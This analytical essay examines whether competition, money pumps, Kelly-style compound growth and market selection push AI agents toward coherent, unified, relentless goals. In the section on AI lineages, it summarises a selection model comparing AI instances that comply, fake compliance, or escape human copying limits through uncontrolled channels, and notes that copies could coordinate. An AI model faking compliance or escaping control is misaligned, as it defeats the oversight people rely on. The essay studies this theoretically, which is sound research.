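*Why Subagents?* (2019), an earlier essay by John Wentworth, describes an agent that has several goals but can't be pumped. In his example, the agent keeps whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom. It behaves like a committee of two in which each member can veto any trade. The committee never pays to end up back where it started, because it accepts only trades that harm neither member. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any set of preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. His main example of a system that is hard to exploit but has no single utility function is a financial market, whose preferences depend on which traders currently hold the wealth.

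Such a committee is consistent but lacks unity. If it can survive competition indefinitely, money pumps don't select for unity at all.

Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that the committee would not stay as it was. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which Wentworth wrote with a co-author, gives two people these utilities for a shared pizza:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
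| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose that on half of all evenings John and David have mushroom and can switch to anchovy, but John vetoes the switch. On the other half they have anchovy and can switch to pepperoni, but David vetoes it. David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both agree to give up these vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2. Together they now rank the toppings as a single agent would, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy and mushroom.

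The bargain sometimes needs adjusting. If they start with anchovy on three evenings out of four, the same agreement lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. David can instead give up his veto on a random third of the evenings that start with anchovy. They then eat anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time, which raises both averages by 0.25.

This is a better argument for unity than the money pump, because the committee gains even if no rival tries to exploit it. Between two agents with the same mix of goals, the one that has made this bargain among its goals gets more of everything it wants. The argument is also a problem for Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make agents easier to shut down, because agents with a reason to complete their preferences might not leave them incomplete.

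*Why Not Subagents?* lists several conditions for the bargain. Both members must expect roughly the same offers, or they may not find terms they both accept. They must also think ahead when they sign the contract, although in the simple model they consider only the current offer when they trade. The negotiation can also break down. If working out and enforcing a contract takes more resources than it brings in, competition favors leaving the preference gap in place.

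An agent can also approach completeness more gradually, by settling one question each time it applies Thornley's rule. Once the research agent has kept the archive and refused $990, it behaves as if it preferred the archive to $990, and after many trades few open questions may remain. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to predict behavior, while Thornley is concerned with whether an AI will really decide by maximizing expected utility. Settling questions one trade at a time still wouldn't give all copies of an agent the same ranking. A copy that began with the archive and sold it for $1,000 of credit would have settled different questions, and a copy that loses its memory after each task would have to start again.

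### What a utility function leaves open

Even if competition eliminated every agent that fails to maximize expected utility, Shah's objection about the twitching creature would still apply to the survivors, because any behavior fits some utility function, including that of the money pump's victim. The purchasing agent might most prefer to have contract A on Monday, C on Tuesday, B on Wednesday and A again on Thursday, in which case it paid $120 for exactly what it wanted. This is why Bales rejects the third premise. To predict how AI systems will behave, we have to know something about which utility functions they are likely to have.

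One reply is that selection depends on resources, however we describe the agent's tastes. An agent that enjoys going round in circles still ends up $120 behind one that doesn't, and training that rewards results would also discourage the circling. Competition therefore favors agents that care about states of the world, such as having a contract and money in the account, over agents that care about a particular sequence of actions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests a related test: call behavior goal-directed when a utility function is a shorter way to predict it than listing the actions. A utility function for the twitching creature has to list every twitch, so it saves nothing, while "get the parcel to this address" predicts thousands of a delivery robot's turns.

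The reply gives a good reason to expect agents that aim at outcomes, and Shah also thinks people will probably build them. But that reason depends on what training and markets reward, which doesn't follow from the theorems. An agent can also aim at outcomes without being relentless. For example, an agent that wants one reliable contract for under $500 a month, and stops looking when it has one, can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

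### How consistent language models are

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a rate below 1% in the largest. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested Meta's Llama models on choices between gambles, and one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, accounted for 7 of the 11 violations of transitivity. If this trend held generally, competitors would soon have few inconsistent preferences left to exploit.

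In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test. They took 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* set, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers A to B and an improved A to the original, but B to the improved A, has a cycle that a rival could exploit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept the seven versions in order in 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is strict, since a model fails if it chooses an outcome 50% of the time but an improved version only 48% of the time, and a rival could hardly make money from a dip that small.

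A model's choices can also be inconsistent because it mixes several rankings, each consistent on its own. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models on four sets of comparisons. In one set, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain such patterns. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. The effective number of rankings on these dilemmas was about 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B, while Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one.

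How easily a model of this kind can be exploited depends on how often it changes rankings. Suppose the purchasing agent picks one of its three criteria at random for each offer. It then accepts each of the reseller's swaps with probability 2/3, so the reseller needs about 375 offers to make the 250 swaps that empty the agent's budget. If the agent picks one criterion and keeps it for the whole negotiation, the reseller can't complete even one full cycle of swaps.

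Sellers may have an easier way to exploit an agent than finding a cycle in its preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models chose coherently with respect to economic content, but that economically irrelevant features of the menu also affected their choices. Whoever writes the menu could take advantage of this.

### How strong the pressure is

Suppose a reseller discovers the purchasing agent's cycle and gets through five laps before the owner notices, for a loss of $600. Checking every purchase for cycles costs $20 a month, so the check pays for itself only if the monthly chance of meeting such a reseller is above 3.3%. If the owner instead limits the agent to two paid switches a month, the most it can lose is $80, and the check is worth adding only if the chance is above 25%. A cheap limit on switching therefore removes most of the pressure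 to make the preferences themselves consistent.

The pressure toward consistent preferences is stronger where offers are frequent, switching is quick and rivals can study the agent, as in automated trading. It is weaker where the agent's values differ between settings that rivals can't trade between. An agent might prioritize speed when it buys contracts for a live service and price when it buys them for testing. A reseller can exploit the difference only by moving the same contract back and forth between the two settings, which is impossible if each contract works in only one of them.

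Bales similarly concludes that AI will probably come closer to avoiding exploitation in the situations it meets most often, and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. An agent under that pressure has reason to fix the conflicts in its preferences that rivals can easily exploit, but it can still keep several values, a point at which it has enough, and rules it won't break.

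## Compound growth under risk and the mixed behaviour it can favour

An agent with consistent preferences can still go broke if it maximises expected wealth. Money and copies of an agent both compound, so each period multiplies what the last one left. Over many periods, the type with the highest growth rate, which is the average logarithm of its multipliers, comes to dominate. This may not be the type with the highest average multiplier.

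Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, compare a population whose members always leave three offspring with one whose members all leave two in half of the generations and four in the other half. Both average three, but over two generations the steady population multiplies by 3 × 3 = 9 and the variable one typically by 2 × 4 = 8. After 20 generations the steady population is about 3.2 times as large. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multipliers, which is 1.10 for the steady population and 1.04 for the variable one. If a multiplier is ever zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and no later growth can make up for it.

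### Kelly's gambler

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) applied this logic to a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire. *The Kelly Criterion* (Lynn) works through an even-money bet that a gambler wins 60% of the time.

Staking everything each round gives the highest expected wealth, turning $100 into an expected $120 after one round and $619 after ten. But after ten rounds the gambler has a 0.6% chance of holding $102,400 and a 99.4% chance of having nothing. A gambler who keeps playing this way is certain to be ruined eventually.

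If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of the money each time, the growth rate is 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*). It peaks where 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2.

| Share staked | Change in expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2% | +1.5% |
| 20% | +4% | +2.0% |
| 40% | +8% | −0.2% |
| 50% | +10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | +20% | Ruin |

A gambler who bets 20% of their current money each round at even odds, and wins 180 of 300 rounds, turns $100 into about $42,000. One who bets half each time loses nearly everything over the same rounds, even though every bet had a positive expected profit.

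So a relentless maximizer of expected resources can lose to a more cautious rival. An agent that wanted only the highest expected logarithm of its wealth would stake 20% and be just as single-minded, so having only one goal isn't what makes the maximizer lose. The result also doesn't show that competition quickly leads people to bet sensibly. In an experiment Lynn describes, Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people with financial or quantitative training $25 each and half an hour to bet on this same coin. Only 21% reached the $250 cap on winnings, and 28% went bust.

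Kelly pointed out an exception. If the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. A coding agent that gets a fresh budget for each task is in much the same position, because a failed task doesn't shrink its next budget. Its losses compound only if failures lead its owner to run fewer copies.

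Brennan and Lo cite Paul Samuelson's objection that Kelly's rule is best only for people who value money logarithmically. An agent that values each dollar equally makes no mistake, by its own standards, when it stakes everything. Brennan and Lo find the rule much more compelling in biology, where the question is which types survive.

### Types that mix their actions

In evolutionary biology, Overton and Sharkey (2021), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, define a bet-hedger as a strategy that has lower average fitness than its rival but wins because its fitness varies less. According to *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013), researchers have suggested examples ranging from bacteria to birds. Sometimes every individual plays safe, which Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive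 strategies within generations*, call conservative bet-hedging. A lineage can also hedge by having its members do different things, so that some of them do well whatever happens.

Brennan and Lo's binary-choice model describes a lineage whose members differ in this way. Each individual takes action *a* with probability *f* and action *b* otherwise, reproduces, and dies. Its offspring inherit *f*, which defines their type. In one example, all individuals in a generation face the same conditions, which are good in 60% of generations. Action *a* yields three offspring in good generations and *b* yields none, while in bad generations the numbers are reversed.

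A type that always takes *a* has the highest average, 1.8 offspring, but it dies out in the first bad generation. A type that takes *a* 60% of the time averages only 1.56, but it multiplies by 1.8 in good generations and by 1.2 in bad ones. In the long run it grows by about 53% per generation, and no other mix does better.

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated a similar case. Animals nest either in a valley, which floods when it rains, or on a plateau, which is too hot when the sun shines. The sun shines 75% of the time. The types of animal differ in how often they choose the valley, and the simulation began with ten animals of each type. The first 13 generations happened to be sunny. By then the type that always chose the valley numbered 15.9 million, while the type that chose it 75% of the time numbered about 31,000. Then it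 rained, and the type that always chose the valley died out. By generation 25, the mixed type had reached 174 million.

An observer at generation 13 would have concluded that competition overwhelmingly favored the single-minded type. A run of 13 sunny generations is unusual, with a probability of about 2.4%. But if it rained in only one generation in a hundred on average, the single-minded type would more likely than not stay ahead for over 60 generations. A good record between disasters is therefore weak evidence of which types will last.

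Mixing wins only if each action sometimes does much worse than the other. The exact condition is that the expected ratio of *a*'s offspring to *b*'s and the expected ratio of *b*'s to *a*'s are both above 1. Suppose 60% of generations are good, and *a* yields 3 offspring in good generations and 2 in bad ones, while *b* yields 1 and 2.5. The expected ratio of *b*'s offspring to *a*'s is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2.5/2 = 0.7. This is below 1, so the type that always takes *a* wins, even though *b* does better in bad generations.

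Growth favours mixed behaviour only if the risk is also shared. If each individual's luck were independent, a large population that always took *a* would multiply by about 1.8 every generation with almost no danger of extinction. Brennan and Lo calculate that it would grow 17.6% faster than the best mixed type can under shared risk, making it about 3,325 times as large after 50 generations. Haaland and colleagues likewise found that risk-prone strategies evolve where individuals' fortunes are less correlated.

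The same is true of money. Suppose a firm gives 1,000 agents a dollar each, has each agent stake it on a separate bet with a 60% chance of doubling it, and pools the proceeds. The firm will have about $1,200, and it can repeat this every round. If all the agents stake their dollars on the same bet, the firm has a 40% chance of losing everything. Competition can therefore reward an agent that maximizes expected resources if its copies take independent risks, and eliminate it if they all take the same risk.

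Good forecasts reduce the need to hedge. A type that could predict the conditions would take *a* before good generations and *b* before bad ones, and triple every time. Its behaviour would still vary, but the conditions would determine each choice. Brennan and Lo define intelligence as any positive correlation between behaviour and reproductive success, and show that selection stops increasing it when the drawbacks of further improvement outweigh the benefits.

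Even with shared risk, a higher growth rate doesn't guarantee success in a small population. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* shows that the variability of growth also matters, because a type may die out before its long-run advantage takes effect.

### Helping humans as insurance

AI instances in the same lineage share weights, data centers and suppliers, so they also share many risks. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* applies the binary-choice model to them. Here, an individual is enough computing power to run one copy of a reference model, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes a few months to a year.

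In each cycle, an instance takes one of two actions. In the self-directed action, it puts all the resources it earns into making further instances. In the aligned action, it uses a fraction *c* of those resources to provide a service to humans, such as public-health work. "Aligned" here describes what an instance does, whatever its goals are.

With probability *p*, a shock hits the whole lineage. It might be a fault in the shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. The instances then need restoring. The lineage's own capacity to restore them is *R*, and human help adds *H* for each instance that receives it. Humans help an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. If *m* is the number of successors that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal cycle, and humans give no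 rewards in normal cycles, the averages are:

| Action | Successors after a shock | Successors in a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | *sH* + *R* | *m*(1 − *c*) |
| Self-directed | (1 − *s*)*H* + *R* | *m* |

Helping humans costs something in normal cycles and pays off after a shock, like an insurance premium. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, a lineage whose aligned share is *f* has a growth rate of *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*), plus terms that don't depend on *f*. This is highest at *f* = *p*/*c*. In general, when humans restore instances but give no other rewards, the favored aligned share is

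*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*R*/*H*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one.

Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge term is the value of alignment as insurance. Leakage reduces that value because humans mistakenly restore some self-directed instances, which get the insurance without giving anything up for it. Substitution also reduces it because a lineage that can repair itself has less need of human help.

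With a shock in 2% of cycles and an alignment cost of 10%, the formula gives:

| Targeting accuracy | Own restoration capacity, relative to the human one | Favored aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 10% | About 10% |
| 90% | 0 | About 8% |
| 90% | 10% | 0 |

In the first case, a fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first shock eliminates it. A lineage that is 20% aligned gives up only 2% of its normal growth for protection. It also outgrows a fully aligned lineage by about 5% per cycle, because full alignment sacrifices more growth for protection than such rare shocks justify.

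The alignment that selection favors drops quickly to zero as the lineage gets better at restoring itself or as human targeting gets less accurate. With these values, selection favors no alignment once the lineage's own restoration capacity reaches about 20% of the human one, even with perfect targeting. If the lineage can't restore itself at all, targeting must still be more than about 85.5% accurate for selection to favor any alignment. If humans restore every instance alike, selection never favors alignment. Helping humans may make them better able to support AI, but a self-directed rival then gets the same support without helping.

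Rewards in normal cycles have a stronger effect. If humans target perfectly and add 5% to an aligned instance's normal yield, the favored share in the first case doubles to 40%. A 10% reward makes up for all the yield lost to alignment, so selection favors full alignment over mixing. If humans target with 90% accuracy, the reward has to be 12.5% to do the same. The result supports Cowen's earlier suggestion that people can shape AI by rewarding good work, as long as they can recognize it.

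### Autonomy, evasion and the limits of the model

If a lineage can invest in repairing itself, selection favors whichever of alignment and self-repair restores more after a shock per unit of resources. With perfect targeting, and if full alignment takes 10% of resources, each unit spent on alignment brings ten units of human restoration capacity. Once a unit spent on self-repair brings more than ten, the favored aligned share drops straight to zero. The lineage still spends about 2% of its resources on protection against shocks, but none of that goes to serving people.

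Growth in the number of AI instances can have the same effect without any new technology. When a fixed amount of human help is split among more instances, each gets less on average. If the AI population can also grow without that help, alignment eventually disappears and does not return. People may also weaken the incentive themselves, because judging AI behavior takes effort and those who leave it to others still share the benefits.

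Humans can also restrict the copying of instances they judge self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four types under such a penalty: one that is openly self-directed, one that complies, one that fakes compliance, and one that escapes by copying itself through channels humans don't control. In their example, compliance costs 10% of growth, faking 15% and escape 20%, and humans misjudge 10% of the instances that comply or are openly self-directed. Growth relative to an unpenalized self-directed instance is then:

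| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Fakes compliance | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a weaker penalty, self-direction does better. With a harsher one, faking does better, because compliant instances that humans misjudge lose too much. If humans made no such errors, there would be no upper limit in this example, so better evaluation helps more than harsher punishment.

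Nobody knows how often a real lineage will suffer the kind of shock the model describes. Lo and Zhao treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions and note that *p*/*c* depends on how long a cycle lasts. They also tried 400,000 combinations of illustrative values, with no self-repair, to see whether selection favored enough alignment for humans to survive as AI became abundant. It did in 2.4% of cases, and in 36.4% when humans also offered a reward of 20%. The difference shows how much the result depends on rewards, though neither figure is the probability of a real outcome.

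The model also leaves out the firms that choose which systems to build, and agents that foresee selection and plan around it. Many of its results assume that the AI population is always at the favored share, which could take a long time to reach. In the first case above, a lineage that is 10% aligned grows about 0.4% per cycle more slowly than one that is 20% aligned. If the two start equally common, the 20% lineage needs about 590 cycles on average to become ten times as common, or nearly 150 years at three months per cycle. Learning could shorten this time, as it does in Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation.

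### One maximizer with varied members

From the outside, a lineage that settles at 20% looks like a coherent maximizer of expected log growth. Its behavior follows from that single quantity, and we can use it to predict how the mix will change if shocks become more common or humans get worse at targeting. That makes it a far more useful description than a utility function invented to fit a twitching creature. So competition can produce something like unity in the lineage as a whole.

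But no part of the lineage has to represent that quantity or plan for it. Individual instances sometimes help people and sometimes serve themselves, and they don't maximize their own expected number of successors. Biologists have disagreed about how to interpret such behavior. Brennan and Lo report that Cooper and Kaplan saw a form of altruism in individuals that seem to sacrifice their own fitness for the population, while Grafen proposed a measure of fitness based on the growth rate of survivors. In practice, an AI lineage with no planner can still crowd people out, but it can't form a strategy for doing so.

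Varied behavior is also weak evidence of varied values. An agent whose only goal was the log growth of its lineage might deliberately assign a fifth of its copies to help people. Values that depend on context could produce the same split without a plan, if about a fifth of the copies are in situations that trigger helpfulness at any time. But when all the copies face the same situation, they may all respond the same way.

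Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case, in which every instance in a lineage takes the same action in a given cycle. Mixing then brings no gain, because in each cycle alignment insures either the whole lineage or none of it. The lineage's growth rate becomes a weighted average of the rates under full alignment and full self-direction, so whichever of the two grows faster wins. With 2% shocks, a 10% cost and perfect targeting, full alignment wins only if the lineage's own restoration capacity is below about 0.6% of the human one. When instances act independently, some alignment survives until that capacity reaches about 20% of the human one.

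However, the gain disappears when all the copies act the same way, and copies that coordinate don't have to do that. They could agree that a fifth of them will help people and the rest will reinvest. That would preserve the mix, but it would also give the lineage the planner it otherwise lacks.

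## Which traders keep their wealth in competitive markets

Unlike a lineage's growth rate in Lo and Zhao's model, the growth rate of a trader's wealth depends on what rivals do, because their trades set the prices the trader faces. Economists have argued since the 1950s over who survives in such markets. Many expected the survivors to be firms that maximize profit and investors who forecast well, whether or not they set out to do so.

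### Selection without intent

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. Anyone who knows where the stations are can predict that traffic will soon continue on that road alone. The travelers still moving were lucky, though they may look farsighted. Firms likewise survive by making a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they do.

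A firm can make a profit without maximizing it, because it only has to do better than its actual rivals. Luck can also last a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. So if enough trading agents started at the same time, one that has stayed ahead of its rival for a decade may have no skill.

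In 1953, Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion that economists can treat firms as if they maximized returns, even if managers follow habit. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) recounts his argument that a firm will gain the resources to expand if it happens to act as an informed maximizer would, while other firms will lose resources. But *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) points out that selection can only work on behavior that some firm already displays. If no firm maximizes returns, the one that comes closest will win.

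Gary Becker argued in 1962 that markets can look rational even when nobody in them is. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a blog post, uses onions to explain why. When their price rises, a fixed grocery budget buys fewer of them, so even shoppers who choose at random will buy fewer on average. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* examines a model in which consumers pick any affordable combination of goods with equal probability. Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents each split $100 this way between computing time and data. They spend an average of $50 each on computing, which buys 50 hours at $1 an hour but only 25 at $2. Their total demand looks like that of a maximizer, though none of them has preferences.

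Israel Kirzner replied that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality, because the argument assumes that consumers take prices as given (Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). Even so, Becker's example shows that an orderly market is poor evidence of coherent agents. The random shoppers in it also stay in the market as long as someone renews their budgets.

Sidney Winter, and later Winter with Richard Nelson, worked out a case in which Friedman is right. If firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, prices stay fixed and every firm has the same technology, profit maximizers grow fastest and take over. But Nelson and Winter warned that the ranking of rules by profit may change with market conditions, and that the growth of a successful type can change those conditions. Suppose a fast-trading agent's daily earnings fall steadily from $10 when no other agent trades fast to $2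 when all do, while a slower agent always earns $5. Fast trading spreads until about 63% of agents use it. Both kinds then earn $5, and neither disappears. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that such a process may never settle, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones along the way.

Firms large enough to affect their rivals' profits can also outlast a profit maximizer by giving up some profit when doing so costs their rivals more. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* calls this spiteful behavior. Suppose two firms would earn $10 million each, and one starts a price war that leaves it with $6 million and its rival with $3 million. The aggressor earns less than it would have, but is now more likely to outlast its rival. This supports the idea that competition selects for aggression, but only where a few firms dominate the market.

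### Patience and accurate beliefs

The market selection hypothesis is that markets move wealth toward rational decision-makers. *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarizes a result from Blume and Easley (1992). Among traders who save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their next outcome end up with all the wealth, much as Kelly's gambler would. If nobody does this, the most prosperous traders need not be the best forecasters. A trader with consistent preferences can even lose everything to one whose trading rule fits no rational preferences, if that rule makes wealth grow faster.

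Sandroni, and then Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, let traders choose how much to save. The main result rests on these assumptions:

- Markets are complete, so traders can bet on or insure against every possible event.
- Traders live forever, maximize expected utility and discount each later period by a constant factor.
- They always want more, but each extra unit is worth less to them than the last, and they would pay almost anything to avoid having nothing.
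- The economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds.
- No trader rules out an event that can happen.

In the simplest case, each round is independent of the others and beliefs stay fixed. A trader's survival index is then

ln β − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where β is the trader's discount factor, *p* is the true probability of an event and *q* is the trader's estimate of it. The sum runs over all possible events. It measures how far the beliefs diverge from the truth, and it is zero when they are exactly right. Any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually consumes almost nothing.

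Accuracy matters because traders give up consumption in futures they think unlikely to get more in futures they think likely. Someone with wrong beliefs sells claims on what actually happens. Patience matters because patient traders put off consumption and keep more wealth invested. Enough patience can make up for bad forecasts, as in this example of two traders who bet on a fair coin:

| | Accurate trader | Patient trader |
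|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of heads | 50% | 60% |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Log of discount factor | −0.051 | −0.020 |
| Divergence from the truth | 0 | 0.020 |
| Survival index | −0.051 | −0.041 |

Suppose two traders with logarithmic utility bet on a fair coin. The patient trader has a discount factor of 0.98 and believes heads has a 60% chance, while the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and believes the chance is 50%. Each saves a share of wealth equal to the discount factor and divides it between heads and tails according to belief. A head multiplies the ratio of the patient trader's wealth to the accurate trader's by (0.98 × 0.6)/(0.95 × 0.5), or 1.238, and a tail multiplies it by 0.825. A head and a tail together therefore multiply it by 1.022. If they start with equal wealth, the patient trader typically has 99% of the total after about 430 flips, though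 there is still a 13% chance that the accurate trader is richer by then. Prices eventually imply a 60% chance of heads, although the coin is fair. The patient trader would still end up with nearly all the wealth if it believed heads had a 62% chance.

If an event's true probability is 50%, two equally patient traders who put it at 40% and 60% have the same index. Neither is driven out of the market, but wealth moves back and forth between them, and prices move with it. When they hold similar amounts of wealth, their errors roughly cancel and prices are about right. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that models which select the single most accurate trader lose this benefit of diverse beliefs.

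### What the index leaves out

The index doesn't depend on what a trader wants to consume. Equally patient and accurate agents do equally well whether they spend their income on proving theorems, on animal shelters, or on one or the other depending on the situation. Varying how much an agent saves lowers its score only slightly. An accurate agent that saves 98% in half of all rounds and 90% in the rest scores about −0.063, while one that always saves 94% scores −0.062. So this kind of competition puts pressure on the average amount an agent saves, but hardly any on how unified its goals are.

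The theorem also can't show that markets select for consistency or relentlessness, because it assumes that every trader maximizes expected utility and always wants more. Blume and Easley describe a 2008 model by Scott Condie in which some traders instead judge each portfolio by the worst odds they consider possible. These traders can survive by declining to bet when total resources are steady and their own income is safe. When total resources fluctuate, traders who accept that risk and judge it correctly earn a return for it and drive the cautious traders out, at least if the range of odds the cautious traders consider possible extends on all sides of the true odds.

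A fast-growing economy can favor agents that are harder to satisfy, which brings the theory closer to relentlessness. If total resources grow without limit, a trader's success also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. A trader who expects to be richer later has a reason to consume now, while each unit is worth more, but this reason is weaker if that value falls slowly. Suppose the accurate trader values consumption by its square root and the patient one by its logarithm, which flattens faster. By Blume and Easley's formula, the accurate trader's index rises by half the economy's log growth rate relative to the other's, so the accurate trader wins once growth exceeds about 2.2% per round. Both traders in this example, however, want more without end.

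In these models, a trader can lose its wealth without making a mistake. The impatient trader consumes early because it prefers to, and by its own standards it would gain nothing from copying the winner. Selection can therefore remove an agent with consistent preferences and correct beliefs.

### Optimists and noise traders

When markets are incomplete, bad forecasts can be an advantage. In Blume and Easley's example, two equally patient traders can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One trader knows this, while the other believes it triples. Given their preferences, the accurate trader saves a quarter of its wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of the total after ten periods. If they could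 also trade a security that paid off only when the return was double, the accurate trader could bet against the optimist, and the optimist would lose. Beker and Chattopadhyay built another incomplete market, with money and one risky asset, in which a patient trader with correct beliefs disappears.

Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann made a more general case for noise traders, who trade on useless information. In their 1990 model, noise traders take more risk and can earn higher expected returns, but their number is fixed. In their 1991 paper, they argue that any one overconfident trader will probably do badly, but that the wealth of a lucky few grows fast enough to raise the group's share. They assume that trading doesn't affect prices, so nobody can profit from overconfident traders' errors.

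Blume and Easley object that the argument about the lucky few requires infinitely many traders. If infinitely many gamblers each staked everything, every round, on a separate coin with a 60% chance of winning, the group's wealth would grow by 20% a round forever. With a thousand gamblers, there is a 96% chance that all of them are broke after 20 rounds. A million gamblers would reach the same chance only about 14 rounds later.

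The objection assumes that winners don't share with losers, so it is much weaker when copies of an AI agent pool the proceeds of independent bets, like the firm's 1,000 agents in the earlier example. De Long and colleagues' argument may therefore be stronger for AI lineages than for human investors.

### Profit maximizers that go bankrupt

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, challenge Friedman. They define profit as the expected value of all future payouts to a firm's owners, with later payouts discounted. A firm that maximizes this keeps its earnings until its capital reaches a certain level, then pays out everything above it, because money beyond that point is worth more to the owners than to the firm. Since its capital never grows past this level, the firm is certain to fail eventually, when a long enough run of losses uses that capital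 up.

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and its owners discount the future at 5% a year. Dutta and Radner's formulas give a best reserve of about $8.4 million, and a firm that has reached it lasts an average of about 120 more years. If the owners discount at 20%, the best reserve falls to $3.6 million and the average remaining life to under seven years. If the firm instead starts with $8.4 million and pays out a steady $500,000 a year, it has an 88% chance of never failing.

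This cautious firm is worth about $9.4 million to its owners at the 5% rate, compared with $20 million for the maximizer. It can still attract investors if they can't get a better return elsewhere. Dutta and Radner show that when the most productive firms are scarce, some of them can pay investors the going rate without maximizing profit. As new firms keep arriving, the ones that can survive forever accumulate, and eventually almost none of the survivors are profit maximizers. But in a related model by Dutta and Sundaram, which Dutta and Radner mention, the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth even though firms that aim at survival come to outnumber them.

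Instant copying weakens Dutta and Radner's result. If starting a firm has costs that investors can't recover, and anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors have no reason to fund a firm that doesn't maximize profit. Maximizers still go bankrupt, but other maximizers replace them. The result holds again if there is any delay in copying. AI agents are much easier to copy than firms, but their owners' licenses, customers and private data are not.

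### Agents that hold budgets for their owners

These models apply most directly to AI agents that trade on their own account and reinvest what they earn. They apply much less to an agent whose owner collects the profits and renews its budget, as happens with the coding agent at each new task. An owner can also cover an agent's losses for years. Friedman allowed for this exception, since a business that loses money can continue if someone outside keeps funding it.

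When an agent reinvests, its effective patience depends largely on how much its owner withdraws. The agent's own values matter if they lead it to spend money on something else. Suppose two agents make the same accurate forecasts, but one reinvests 98% of its wealth each round and the other reinvests 95%, because it spends the extra 3% on causes its owner never asked it to support. If they start with equal wealth, the first has 99% of their combined wealth after about 148 rounds. Many trading agents may run on the same few models and make similar forecasts, in which case differences in saving would largely determine which agents keep their wealth. Competition would then select against expensive side projects, but not against side constraints that cost little or a mixture of goals that the agent pursues with the same money.

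Real markets for AI agents will also be incomplete. An agent can't easily insure itself against its owner switching it off, and many owners will limit how much their agents can borrow or stake. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank markets with and without such restrictions when traders hold different beliefs. Limits on bets slow the transfer of wealth, because an accurate agent can win only a limited amount from an inaccurate one at a time.

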